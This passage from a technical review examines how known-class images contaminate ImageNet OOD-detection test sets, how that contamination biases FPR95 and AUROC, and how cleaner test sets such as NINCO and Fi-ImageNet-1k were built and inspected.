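When building NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues removed any image in which an object of a known class was even partly visible, or in which they couldn't tell whether the object belonged to a known class. This is a sensible rule for building a test set, where losing a good image does little harm. In an audit, counting every doubtful fragment as in-distribution (ID) would inflate the share of images reported as ID, so a separate "unclear" category is useful.

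Volkov and colleagues first asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators found a minivan and a car wheel in a photograph of a balloon, and a T-shirt and a sock in one of a fountain. These objects were only a few dozen pixels across, and annotators recognised them from context after zooming in. The labels therefore depended on how hard each annotator looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first glance.

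Adopting this rule would make an OOD audit easier to repeat, but it would leave some known objects in the test set. Auditors could instead fix the viewing conditions, for example by using a set image size with no zooming, and mark anything recognisable only from context as unclear.

**Imitations and reflections.** Annotators working on ReImageNet kept asking whether a toy gun is a gun and whether a face in a mirror is a face. Volkov and colleagues added tags for toys and drawings, for reflections (such as a television visible only in a barbershop mirror), and for objects identifiable only by reading text in the picture. Later users can include or exclude these cases without rechecking every image, and an OOD audit could use the same tags.

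Annotators can miss objects of known classes even when they follow rules. The ReImageNet annotators marked 474 validation images as showing no ImageNet-1K class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two more annotators examine each image, with a third joining when they disagreed. They confirmed only 205 (43.2%) as OOD. Another 197 (41.6%) showed an object of a known class, and 72 (15.2%) remained ambiguous. These images were unusually difficult because each had been assigned to a known class when ImageNet was built. The same error rate would therefore not apply to a random sample of Places.

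The result suggests that an audit is likely to err by missing known objects. An annotator needs to find only one known object to mark an image as ID, but has to rule out 1,000 classes to mark it as OOD. Missed objects lower the contamination rate, so the rates of Bitterwolf and colleagues are more likely to be too low than too high.

### Does a background object make an image ID?

Most people would describe the photograph of a flying fox in front of some oranges as a picture of a bat. A user who wants to hear about unfamiliar animals would want the detector to flag it and would have no use for the answer "orange". On this view, the detector is right to reject the image, and an audit that counts it as ID exaggerates the problem.

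However, an ImageNet-1K label usually comes from the search query that retrieved the photograph, and it often names something other than the most prominent object. Volkov and colleagues found that 33.3% of the validation images show more than one known class. One image labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard, a mobile phone, a hooded sweatshirt and a T-shirt. The validation images serve as the ID data, so a detector has to accept nearly all of them, including those in which the labelled object is off to one side. It would be inconsistent to require the detector to accept a minor object in a validation photograph and reject the same object in an OOD photograph.

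A rule based on prominence would also be hard to apply. Volkov and colleagues record which objects are "dominant", meaning that a viewer notices them immediately, but they call this judgement subjective. A picture can have several dominant objects, or its only known object may not be dominant.

Bitterwolf and colleagues add that a test set should stay valid as models improve. If a future classifier correctly identifies the oranges that today's classifier overlooks, the test would count that as a mistake.

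These arguments justify keeping the flying fox out of the OOD set, but they don't show that a detector is wrong to flag it. OOD can't be defined as "shows something unfamiliar" either, because nearly every ImageNet photograph also shows something outside the 1,000 classes. The safest course is to leave mixed images out of the test, instead of moving them to the ID side as the SC-OOD benchmark does. A researcher who regards the flying fox as OOD then loses a test image, but no detector is scored against a disputed label.

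The objection does not apply to categorical contamination, since hay is the subject of a hayfield picture. Accepting it could lower the rates for sets with many stray objects, but the size of the reduction is unknown because the published table combines background objects with prominent ones. A new audit could record how prominent each known object is and report two rates, one for all known objects and one for dominant objects only.

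### Duplicate photographs

An audit by eye can also miss a photograph that appears in both the in-distribution and out-of-distribution sets. In *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) verified one such case in July 2026. The Places file `i_igloo_00004659.jpg` and the ImageNet validation file `ILSVRC2012_val_00042483.JPEG` contain the same photograph at 600×480 pixels. The files differ only in their encoding, with 72.9% of colour values identical and a typical difference of about 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 255 (a peak signal-to-noise ratio of 51.5 dB).

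A detector gives the two copies almost the same score, so it gets one right and one wrong unless the threshold falls between them. One of the two labels must be wrong, but the duplication doesn't show which. The validation set has errors too. By Volkov and colleagues' count, 3.8% of its images show no known class.

De la Jara and colleagues then tested how similar the older OOD sets are to ImageNet in general. They split each class's validation images in half, using 25,000 images as a gallery and holding out the other 25,000 as ID images to compare with it. They also took 5,000 OOD images each from iNaturalist, Places, Textures and SUN, another collection of scenes. For each held-out ID image and each OOD image, they found the most similar gallery image using the features of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text. They set a similarity threshold that 95% of the held-out ID images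 pass, and between 93.7% and 99.3% of the OOD images also passed it.

De la Jara and colleagues rightly warn against reading this as a contamination rate of over 90%. The threshold is set to accept 95% of held-out ID images. Most of those images have no copy in the gallery, and their closest match is another photograph with similar content, so the threshold has to be far too low to identify duplicates. An OOD photograph of a wild flower can pass because the gallery contains some other flower. The audit of the iNaturalist plants found known classes in only 2.5% of the images, whereas at least 93.7% of the iNaturalist images pass the similarity test.

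The pass rate is the FPR95 of a simple detector that scores an image by its closest ImageNet neighbour. It shows that this detector is poor and that the older OOD sets look more like ImageNet than researchers had assumed. De la Jara and colleagues cite these problems as a reason for using the OpenOOD v1.5 test sets instead, but that collection includes SSB-hard, which has a contamination rate of 41.6%.

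Finding actual duplicates takes a much higher threshold. Ramos, Ramos and Garcia (2025), in *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets*, also compare CLIP features, and treat two images as identical if their cosine similarity is at least 0.98 and as nearly identical if it is between 0.95 and 0.98. They checked the thresholds by searching for 5,000 photographs in a collection of 31,783 that contained them.

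| Threshold | Unaltered copies found | Altered copies found | False matches per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 100% | 8% | 0 |
| 0.95 | 100% | 16% | At most 0.0000002 |

The search missed most of the altered copies, which had undergone changes such as cropping, rotation, recolouring or added noise. Any count of duplicates found this way is therefore a minimum. False matches are rare, but comparing 10,000 OOD images with 50,000 validation images involves 500 million pairs. At a false-match rate of 0.0000002, about 100 matches would be wrong. A person should check every match before removing an image.

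Ramos and colleagues searched seven standard image collections for test images that had leaked into the training data. They usually found identical images for less than 3% of a test split, and nearly identical ones for up to 7%. The same search is worth running between an OOD set and the ImageNet-1K training images, because a classifier may have learned to assign an OOD photograph to a known class if it appeared in training.

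### How far software can help

The simplest way to help annotators is to show them a list of suggested classes. For NINCO, Bitterwolf and colleagues displayed a vision transformer's five most likely classes next to each image, so that people didn't have to remember all 1,000. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), annotators relabelled images from 625 ImageNet classes with the top 20 predictions on screen, and found no correct ImageNet-1K label for about 5% of the images.

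More capable models can help correct annotators' errors, but they also make mistakes. Volkov and colleagues cite a test on difficult images where GPT-4o, a model from 2024, disagreed with trained annotators. When the annotators looked again, they adopted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half the cases, and judged it wrong in the rest. Letting the model decide would have introduced about as many errors as it fixed, whereas showing its answers to the annotators led to corrections.

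In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues gave their annotators more evidence for each image: a description by GPT-5.4, reverse image search results, the original label, the known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. A fish that ImageNet labels "electric ray" turned out to be a Denison barb, which is not a known class. The annotators still could not settle 980 of the 2,597 images they examined.

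Tools for finding wrong labels are of limited use here, because the source label of an image with incidental contamination is correct. A picture of a zebra labelled "striped", for example, is missing a second label, "zebra", and an auditor needs a tool that finds such omissions. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (2026) uses the agreement of two strong ImageNet classifiers to flag suspicious labels. *When VLMs Meet Image Classification* (2025) addresses both wrong and missing labels by combining several vision-language models with label-cleaning tools and human checks. It covers six classification test sets and reports close agreement with human judgement after the corrections. A trial on OOD sets such as Places would be needed to show how many stray objects the method misses there.

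Using software to choose which images people inspect can also bias the result. If a vision transformer selects the images, people will remove those containing known objects that it recognises, while those containing known objects that it misses will stay in the set. The cleaned set then favours that transformer, because it contains few ID images that the transformer would correctly accept. The label-cleaning experiment with two classifiers avoided a similar problem by cleaning with the models ranked third and fourth and evaluating those ranked first and second.

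Checking a random sample of the unflagged images shows how many ID images the software missed. Suppose a set has 10,000 images, 2,000 of them ID, and the software flags 90% of the ID images and 30% of the OOD ones. People inspect the 1,800 + 2,400 = 4,200 flagged images and remove the 1,800 that are ID. The cleaned set has 8,200 images, of which 200 (2.4%) are still ID. All 200 are among the 5,800 unflagged images, which nobody has inspected. A random sample of 400 of those would contain about 14 ID images, enough to reveal that some were missed and to estimate how many.

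## Calculating how wrong labels change a detector's score

If 2.4% of a test set's images are still ID after cleaning, they can raise FPR95 by at most 2.4 points. The 59.5% in Places could raise it much more. The error depends on the share of ID images and on how often the detector accepts them as ID.

### The formula for FPR95

Suppose a set labelled OOD has $N$ images, and a share $p$ of them show a known class. Let $f$ be the share of the true OOD images that the detector accepts, which is the FPR95 the test should measure. Let $a$ be the share of the mislabelled ID images that it accepts. The detector accepts $(1-p)Nf$ images of the first kind and $pNa$ of the second. Dividing the total by $N$ gives

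$$\mathrm{FPR95}_{\text{observed}} = (1-p)\,f + p\,a.$$

The threshold comes from a separate set of ID images, so the mislabelled images do not move it.

Subtracting $f$ from both sides shows that the error is $p(a-f)$. Contamination therefore raises FPR95 whenever the detector accepts ID images more often than OOD ones, as any useful detector should. A detector that rejected every OOD image in Places and accepted 95% of its ID images would have an FPR95 of 0.595 × 95%, or 56.5%.

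We can check the formula on the toy set from the first section, which has an FPR95 of 40%. Suppose the two highest-scoring OOD images, at 0.92 and 0.83, actually show known classes. Then $p$ is 0.2, and $a$ is 100% because the detector accepts both. It also accepts two of the other eight images, so $f$ is 25%. The formula gives 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40%, which matches the set's FPR95.

### The formula for AUROC

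AUROC is an average over pairs of images, so it splits in the same way. Let $A$ be the probability that a random ID image outscores a random true OOD image, and $B$ the probability that it outscores a random mislabelled ID image. Then

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = (1-p)\,A + p\,B.$$

If the detector can't distinguish the mislabelled images from ordinary ID images, $B$ is 0.5. With $p = 0.2$ and a clean AUROC of 0.95, the observed AUROC is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.86. In the toy set, the ID images win 77 of their 80 pairs with the true OOD images and 12 of their 20 pairs with the mislabelled ones. The formula gives 0.8 × 0.9625 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.89, which matches the earlier count.

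The same problem arises in biology. A laboratory test can show that a protein has some activity, but a failed test does not show that it lacks the activity, so a list of "negative" proteins may include positives. Jain, White and Radivojac (2017), in *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, derived these formulas for such data and solved them for the true values. In the notation used here, with 95% of ID images accepted, their corrections are

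$$f = \frac{\mathrm{FPR95}_{\text{observed}} - 0.95\,p}{1-p}, \qquad A = \frac{\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} - p/2}{1-p}.$$

Both corrections assume that the hidden positives are a random sample of all positives. For OOD sets, this means that mislabelled images get the same scores as ordinary ID images, which can be far from true. On Places, the assumption would limit even a perfect detector to an AUROC of 0.405 + 0.595/2, or about 0.70, but Rozumnyi and colleagues report 0.946 for the vision transformer EVA02-L with the ViM score. Correcting that value gives an AUROC of 1.60, which is impossible. A researcher who wants to correct a published score therefore has to measure $a$ or $B$.

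### When the ranking reverses

If every detector had the same $a$, contamination would shrink the differences between their scores without changing their ranking. The ranking can change when a better detector also accepts more of the mislabelled images.

Suppose half the images in an OOD test set are ID. Detector A accepts 20% of the true OOD images and 80% of the ID images, while detector B accepts 30% and 50% respectively. A is better on both counts, but its observed FPR95 is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 50%, compared with 0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 40% for B.

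In general, the better detector A ranks behind B when

$$p\,(a_A - a_B) > (1-p)\,(f_B - f_A).$$

For these two detectors, the condition is $0.3p > 0.1(1-p)$, so the order reverses once $p$ exceeds 0.25. In eight of the twelve sets in the 2023 audit, more than 25% of the images are ID.

Such a reversal appears in Bitterwolf and colleagues' results for an EfficientNet-B7, a convolutional network. They compared the energy score with a cosine score, which uses the angle between an image's features and the average features of each class. On their Places sample, the energy score had the lower FPR95, at 52.3% against 57.0%. After they removed the ID and unclear images, the cosine score had the lower FPR95, at 31.4% against 39.9%. These figures imply that the energy score had accepted about 60% of the removed images and the cosine score about 73%. The final difference is only 13 of the 153 images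 in the cleaned sample, so it could be partly due to chance.

### Results before and after cleaning

Bitterwolf and colleagues also measured how cleaning the test sets changed FPR95 for two detectors built on the same vision transformer. On Species, FPR95 fell by 25.6 points for MSP and 33.2 points for the Mahalanobis score. On Places, it fell by 19.6 and 26.3 points, respectively.

Dividing each fall by $p$ gives $a - f$, the rate at which the detector accepts the set's ID images minus the rate at which it accepts its OOD images. On Species, this difference is about 45 points for MSP and 58 for Mahalanobis. Mahalanobis separated the two kinds of image better, so the wrong labels worsened its result more. For one strong detector, more than 85% of the supposed false positives on Species showed a known class.

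In 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues compared eleven full test sets with the cleaned subsets that Bitterwolf and colleagues had made from their audit samples. The table gives the lowest FPR95 that EVA02-L reached with any of 21 detector scores.

| Test set | Full set | Cleaned subset | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% | 1.5 |
| 360OpenSetClasses | 11.9% | 7.2% | 4.7 |
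| COOD | 13.8% | 9.0% | 4.8 |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% | 5.7 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% | 9.1 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% | 11.5 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% | 12.5 |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% | 16.1 |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% | 22.7 |
| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% | 25.1 |
| Mean | 22.6% | 12.2% | 10.4 |

Cleaning removes almost half of the average FPR95 and changes which sets look difficult. SSB-easy appears much harder than ImageNet-O on the full sets but easier on the cleaned subsets, although the second comparison is less certain because the subsets contain only 151 and 309 images.

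In seven of the eleven rows, the best detector on the full set is not the best on the cleaned subset, so the fall in FPR95 compares two different detectors. Apart from sampling error, the best detector on the full set improved by at most the amount shown, and the best on the cleaned subset improved by at least that amount. The cleaned values are also somewhat too low, because each is the best of 21 results on a small sample. In each of the other four rows (iNaturalist plants, ImageNet-O, Textures and ImageNet-1K-OOD), the same detector was best on both sets, and its FPR95 fell by 0.7 to 12.5 points.

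Cleaning can also raise FPR95, if a detector accepts the removed images less often than the rest. In Bitterwolf and colleagues' results, wrong labels had made a nearest-neighbour detector using a transformer called DeiT3 look slightly better than it was. The detector had accepted only about 6 of the 32 images removed from OpenImage-O, so cleaning raised its FPR95 from 50.5% to 53.3%.

### How often a detector accepts the mislabelled images

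An upper limit on $a$ follows from the observed FPR95 and $p$ alone. Since $(1-p)f$ cannot be negative, $pa$ cannot exceed the observed FPR95, so

$$a \le \frac{\mathrm{FPR95}_{\text{observed}}}{p}.$$

Using a cleaned subset's FPR95 in place of $f$ gives a closer estimate. The table applies both methods to the September 2026 results for EVA02-L.

| Test set | Observed FPR95 | $p$ | Upper limit on $a$ | $a$ calculated from the cleaned subset |
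|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 25.3% | 59.5% | 43% | 36% |
| Species | 40.2% | 57.0% | 71% | 59% |
| Textures | 21.2% | 25.6% | 83% | 55% |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 20.2% | 89% | 41% |

For example, the last column for ImageNet-O is (18.0 − 0.798 × 12.3)/0.202, or about 41%. For Places and Species, the last column is an upper limit, because the score that wins on the full set is not the one that wins on the cleaned subset. Its true $f$ is therefore probably higher than the value used, and a higher $f$ means a lower $a$.

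EVA02-L thus rejects at least 57% of the Places images that show a known class, although its threshold accepts 95% of the validation images. AUROC leads to a similar conclusion. ViM's AUROC is 0.983 on the cleaned Places subset and 0.946 on the full set, so $B$ is about 0.92. A random validation image therefore outscores a mislabelled Places image about 92% of the time, which means ViM scores most of the mislabelled images more like OOD images than like ordinary ID ones.

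Because $a$ covers hayfields and lagoons, where the known class is the main subject, as well as photographs with known objects in the background, it does not show that the model recognises fewer than 43% of the background objects in Places. If half the ID images had the known object in the background and the detector rejected all the others, it could accept up to 85% of the images with background objects. A detector can also accept an image because the classifier is confident in a wrong class, so acceptance does not imply recognition.

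The choice of detector also matters, because a detector can get a low FPR95 on Places by rejecting ID images. The limit of 43% applies to NNGuide, the best-scoring detector on Places, which combines the logits with distances to training images. Another score on the same network could accept many more ID images.

Because $p$ is estimated from a sample, the upper limit on $a$ is uncertain. For Places, the 95% interval for $p$ is 54.5% to 64.5%, which puts the limit between 39% and 46%. For ImageNet-O, the interval is roughly 16% to 24%. At 24%, the limit is 75%, but at 16% the calculation gives more than 100% and so sets no limit. The estimate of 41% for ImageNet-O has a standard error of about 8 points. The Species results have an additional uncertainty because they cover 10,000 of the 700,000 images, and the share of ID images in that selection may differ from the share in the audited sample.

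### OOD images on the ID side

Some ImageNet-1K validation images are themselves OOD. A detector tends to give them low scores, so they take up places in the lowest 5% that should belong to ID images. This lowers the threshold, so more OOD test images pass as ID.

Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed that 655 of the 50,000 images are OOD. A threshold that accepts 95% of the 50,000 images rejects 2,500. The number of ID images among those 2,500 depends on how many of the 655 fall below the threshold.

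| OOD images below the threshold | ID images rejected, out of 49,345 | True share of ID images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,500 | 94.9% |
| 229 (35%) | 2,271 | 95.4% |
| All 655 | 1,845 | 96.3% |

The middle row is the realistic one for EVA02-L. Its best detector accepts 65% of the 655 images, so only about 35% of them fall below the threshold. (Rozumnyi and colleagues set that threshold without the 655 images, so the share is approximate.)

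A threshold meant to accept 95% of ID images then accepts 95.4%. The effect on FPR95 depends on how many OOD images score close to the threshold. If FPR95 rises by 3 points for each extra point of ID images accepted, the error is about 1.2 points. This is much smaller than the effect of cleaning Places, but large enough to reverse the ranking of two detectors with nearly equal scores.

Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators could not settle 980 images, which adds some uncertainty. If all 980 were OOD and the detector also rejected 35% of them, the true share of ID images accepted would be 96.0%. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided the problem by removing both groups and using the remaining 48,365 images as ID data.

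One formula for AUROC covers label errors in both the ID and OOD sets. Let $q$ be the share of OOD images in the set labelled ID. Drawing one image from each set gives four kinds of pair. The table assumes that mislabelled OOD images score like correctly labelled OOD images, and likewise for ID images.

| From the set labelled ID | From the set labelled OOD | Share of pairs | Probability that the first scores higher |
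|---|---|---|---|
| ID | OOD | $(1-q)(1-p)$ | $A$ |
| ID | ID | $(1-q)\,p$ | $1/2$ |
| OOD | OOD | $q\,(1-p)$ | $1/2$ |
| OOD | ID | $q\,p$ | $1-A$ |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{observed}} = (1-p-q)\,A + \frac{p+q}{2}.$$

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) gave a different proof of this relation in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*. They point out that whatever maximises AUROC on the corrupted data also maximises it on clean data, so under the table's assumption wrong labels can't change how detectors rank by AUROC.

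With 655 OOD images in 50,000, $q$ is 0.0131. In the earlier example, where $p$ is 0.2 and $A$ is 0.95, the observed AUROC falls from 0.860 to 0.854. The real loss is probably smaller, because the 655 images look more like ID images than typical OOD test images do. EVA02-L accepts 65% of the 655 as ID, compared with 16.9% of NINCO images.

### When the "unseen" class was in the training data

Sometimes the entire OOD set is mislabelled. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a test on the Tobacco document collection in which memos served as the OOD class, even though the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference data included them. The same mistake is also possible in image classification with CIFAR or ImageNet.

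The detector under test switches off random groups of the network's attention heads, the parts that relate different pieces of the input to each other. It measures how the network's internal representation changes and applies a Mahalanobis distance to those measurements. Balachandran compared the detector with two standard scores and with a linear classifier that had access to the ID and OOD labels. Balachandran corrected the test by deleting the memos from the training data and retraining the network.

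| Method | AUROC with memos in training | AUROC after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-head detector | 0.326 | 0.911 |
| Mahalanobis score | 0.555 | 0.937 |
| Nearest-neighbour score | 0.634 | 0.924 |
| Linear classifier given the labels | 1.000 | 0.985 |

Here $p = 1$ in the mixture formula, so the observed AUROC is $B$. A value of 0.5 would mean that memos looked as familiar as the ID test documents. The attention-head detector's 0.326 means that a memo looked more familiar than an ID document about two times in three. The original network gave an AUROC of 0.936 when the OOD class was advertisements, which it had never seen, so the method was not broken.

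An AUROC well below 0.5 shows that images labelled OOD tend to score higher than ID images. Mislabelled images that look like ordinary ID images can't cause this on their own. They pull a working detector's AUROC towards 0.5, but $(1-p)A + p/2$ stays above 0.5 as long as $A$ does. An AUROC that low must have another cause, and there are several possibilities.

A simple sign error in the score can cause a reversal, as can a training leak like the one with the memos. Adversarial selection could also cause one, because it collects OOD images that receive high confidence. *Testing the Test* (2026) explains that a new class can cause a reversal even when the data contain no mistakes. If the new class's images lie among those of known classes in the network's feature space, many will look more typical than unusual ID images do.

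To warn of such overlap, *Testing the Test* calculates the share of each image's nearest neighbours in feature space that have a different label, then averages it over the dataset. A high average means that the classes are mixed. This index does not detect training leaks. When Balachandran tried it on CIFAR classifiers, the average was 0.087 with a leak and 0.094 without one. A trained class can form a tight cluster of its own, so its images have few neighbours from other classes even though the whole cluster belongs to the detector's reference data.

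Balachandran treats it as a warning sign when a classifier given the labels separates the classes almost perfectly (an AUROC of at least 0.95) but the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores has an AUROC below 0.65. On ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16 classifiers for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, this rule caught 18 of 20 deliberate leaks and raised one false alarm in 32 clean tests. It missed both leaks of the CIFAR-10 class "cat", where AUROC was about 0.76 and 0.78. The false alarm came from a CIFAR-100 classifier tested on CIFAR-10, where AUROC was 0.635.

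A more reliable check is to remove the suspected class from the detector's reference data and refit the detector, without retraining the network. In the 20 leaked settings, the better score's AUROC rose from 0.25–0.78 to 0.81–1.00 after refitting. MSP has no reference data, so checking it requires the list of training classes or a retrained network.

AUROC can also be high when many labels are wrong. Balachandran also tested two CIFAR-10 classifiers on STL-10, a photograph collection that shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. By content, about 90% of its images are ID, so a detector that accepted known classes from any source would have an AUROC of at most 0.1 + 0.9/2 = 0.55. The better detection scores reached AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.80, probably because they responded to differences in how the two collections' photographs look. The warning rule did not flag either test.

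## Building a test set without known-class objects

A clean test set removes the need to correct scores for wrong labels. Four sets for ImageNet-1K show the main ways of building one: OpenImage-O (2022), NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects", 2023), ImageNet-OOD (2023) and Fi-ImageNet-1k (September 2026).

### Finding the images

The source matters because it determines how many candidates show a known class and whether the OOD images look different from the ID ones.

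Wang and colleagues built OpenImage-O from the test set of OpenImages V3, which has 125,436 photographs from Flickr. The OpenImages collectors gathered these without a list of class names or tags, so the mix of subjects did not depend on search terms.

Bitterwolf and colleagues took 35 of NINCO's 64 classes from Species, seven from Food-101 (photographs of dishes), four each from Caltech-101 (objects) and MYNursingHome (indoor objects), three from Places and one from ImageNet-21K. They collected the other ten themselves, two from iNaturalist and eight from Flickr and other websites. Species and Places were the two most contaminated sets in their audit, but a contaminated collection can still supply good images if people choose the classes carefully and check every picture.

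Yang and colleagues criticise both sets for using sources outside ImageNet, because a detector could exploit the difference in appearance. They drew ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, which was collected by the same process as ImageNet-1K.

Fi-ImageNet-1k is even closer to the ID data, because its images come from the ImageNet-1K validation set. ImageNet's makers searched the web for each class name and asked people to confirm the results. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that these people only had to validate one proposed label, not choose from 1,000. Some wrong pictures got through, and Rozumnyi and colleagues looked for them among 2,597 validation images that the ReImageNet relabelling project had not assigned to any class.

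### Choosing the classes

Bitterwolf and colleagues sought classes for NINCO that were varied, difficult and clearly outside ImageNet-1K. Some are very similar to known classes, such as donut (bagel is known) and Galápagos fur seal (sea lion is known).

Yang and colleagues relied more on rules. They removed the WordNet relatives of known classes, everything under "organism", and any class that a classifier could reasonably treat as part of a known one. For example, a classifier that knows only "dog" and "vehicle" may in effect have learned to tell animals from vehicles, so it is unclear whether a cat is new to it. To avoid such cases, they widened each known class to a category just below an ancestor it shares with another known class, and dropped candidates that fell inside the widened classes.

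They selected 1,000 classes by eye from 2,874 sisters of known classes. The sisters of "microwave", for example, include food processor, ice maker, hot plate, coffee maker and oven, all of which fall directly under "kitchen appliance". Later checks cut the 1,000 classes to 637.

The published class list does not fully match the rules. It includes astronaut, nurse and fireman, although people also come under "organism" in WordNet. Anyone using the set should check the class list as well as the description of how the set was made.

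OpenImage-O has no OOD classes, so it cannot be used to find which kinds of object a detector misses. Fi-ImageNet-1k has labels but no classes chosen in advance. Its annotators named what each picture shows, which produced 522 different labels for 655 images.

The four sets therefore differ in content. At least 37 of NINCO's 64 classes are living things, since they come from Species or iNaturalist, and 58% of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k show animals. ImageNet-OOD has almost no animals, even though ImageNet-1K has hundreds of animal classes. A detector that confuses similar species but handles household objects well will score much higher on ImageNet-OOD than on NINCO or Fi-ImageNet-1k.

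### Inspecting the images

For OpenImage-O, Wang and colleagues had people examine all 125,436 photographs. A classifier suggested ten classes for each photograph, and the labellers saw the most similar ImageNet image from each class for comparison. The researchers spot-checked the results and kept the 17,632 photographs (14%) that two labellers had independently judged OOD.

The 2023 audit still found known classes in 4.9% of a sample, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 7%. One possible reason is that the labellers decided whether the image belonged to one of the ten categories, and someone can reasonably say no to a street scene with a known object in the background. A known object outside those ten categories would also be easy to miss.

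Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected NINCO's images themselves, with a vision transformer's top five known classes on screen. They argue that authors can research doubtful cases more deeply than hired labellers or students and make more consistent decisions. They generally trusted iNaturalist's species labels, because experts curate them, and concentrated on finding objects from known classes. They also removed pictures in which the OOD object was not visible, such as the many iNaturalist photographs that show only an animal's tracks or remains.

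Yang and colleagues checked the images in ImageNet-OOD much less thoroughly. They spent 20 hours choosing classes, or about 5 seconds for each of 13,831 class comparisons, which is quick but feasible. They spent 6 hours reviewing 31,807 images, or about 0.7 seconds each, which is too little time to search the background for a plate. The paper's appendix describes a narrower check of the 1,000 images whose ResNet-50 features were closest to those of ImageNet-1K validation images.

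The size of the finished set also suggests that few images were removed individually. Yang and colleagues drew 50 images per class, which would give 31,850 images for the 637 remaining classes, only 43 more than the final count. If every remaining class started with 50 images, the review removed about 0.14% of them. The audited sets drawn from ImageNet-21K had contamination rates of 20% to 53%. Much of that contamination came from overlapping classes, which ImageNet-OOD's rules exclude, but those rules don't remove stray objects.

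Rozumnyi and colleagues write that every image in ImageNet-OOD was inspected, but these figures are inconsistent with a thorough search for known-class objects. The set includes the classes fried egg and nurse. A fried egg is often on a plate and a nurse may be carrying a stethoscope, both of which are known classes. The 2023 audit did not cover ImageNet-OOD, so someone should check a sample before treating the set as clean.

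For Fi-ImageNet-1k, two annotators independently examined each of the 2,597 candidates, using the five kinds of evidence described earlier. An image counted as OOD only if no known object was visible anywhere in it and the annotators could give its subject a specific label outside ImageNet-1K. When the two disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they marked the image as ambiguous unless all three agreed.

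The descriptions, one of the five kinds of evidence, give little help with stray objects because GPT-5.4, which wrote them, was instructed to consider only the most dominant object. Background objects had to be caught by the annotators or through the list of known classes that a vision-language model ranked closest to the image.

### Why the source affects the result of an inspection

The same inspectors will produce a cleaner set from a cleaner source. Let $p$ be the share of candidates that show a known class, $m$ the share of those that the inspectors wrongly keep, and $k$ the share of true OOD images that they keep. The contamination $p'$ after inspection satisfies

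$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{m}{k}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Inspection multiplies the ratio of ID to OOD images by $m/k$. The next table assumes that inspectors keep 1% of the ID images and 90% of the OOD images.

| ID share before inspection | ID share after inspection |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 1.1% |
| 85% | 5.9% |

OpenImage-O is probably close to the last row. At a rate of 4.9%, about 850 of its images show a known class. If between half and all of the 107,804 discarded photographs were ID, the labellers missed only 0.8% to 1.6% of the ID images. However, ID images probably far outnumbered OOD ones in the source. NINCO's makers made inspection easier by first choosing classes whose images rarely contain known objects.

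### What the 197 missed images show

Fi-ImageNet-1k also tests human checking, because two teams examined the same images. Volkov and colleagues, who ran ReImageNet, gave their annotators two buttons for leaving an image without a class, one for "Not sure" and one for when no ImageNet class was present. They told annotators to choose "Not sure" if they had any doubt. The table shows what Rozumnyi and colleagues' annotators later decided.

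| ReImageNet mark | Images | OOD | ID | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ImageNet class | 474 | 205 | 197 | 72 |
| Not sure | 2,123 | 450 | 765 | 908 |
| Total | 2,597 | 655 | 962 | 980 |

Excluding ambiguous images, 49% of the images in the first row show a known class, even though the ReImageNet annotators could see a vision-language model's top 20 predictions. One person's judgement that an image shows no known class is therefore weak evidence when nearly all the images come from known classes.

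The annotators missed known objects far less than half the time. The validation set contains about 48,365 ID images, so 197 wrong verdicts give an error rate of 0.4%. The annotators also marked only 205 of the 655 confirmed OOD images (31%) as having no class. With these rates, the formula gives a contamination of only 0.3% for a source that is 20% ID.

The real figure for such a source would probably be higher, because the known object in a validation image is usually clearer than a stray plate in a photograph of something else. But some of the 197 may not be mistakes, because ReImageNet's revised rule covers only objects that stand out at first glance, whereas Fi-ImageNet-1k counts a known object anywhere in the picture.

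The second check could also contain errors. Both teams belong to the same research group in Prague and may read the class definitions in similar ways. An outside team could relabel a random sample of the 655 images to test this.

The published totals do not agree either. Volkov and colleagues count 1,886 validation images (3.8%) without a known class. Of the 2,597 candidates, however, only 1,635 are either OOD or ambiguous, and 655 (1.3% of the validation set) are confirmed OOD. Volkov and colleagues were still verifying their labels, so the two papers may use different versions. For now, 1.3% is the better-supported minimum.

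### Handling doubtful images

All four teams tried to leave out doubtful cases, but at different stages. NINCO excludes any image in which it was unclear whether an object was ID. Labellers for OpenImage-O could mark an image "Difficult", and an image needed two OOD labels to be kept. Yang and colleagues mostly removed whole classes that people would confuse with a known one. Rozumnyi and colleagues set aside 980 images, more than a third of their candidates.

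Leaving out images with disputed labels keeps detectors from being penalised for those labels. It also changes what the score measures, because the images people find doubtful are often those that look most like known classes.

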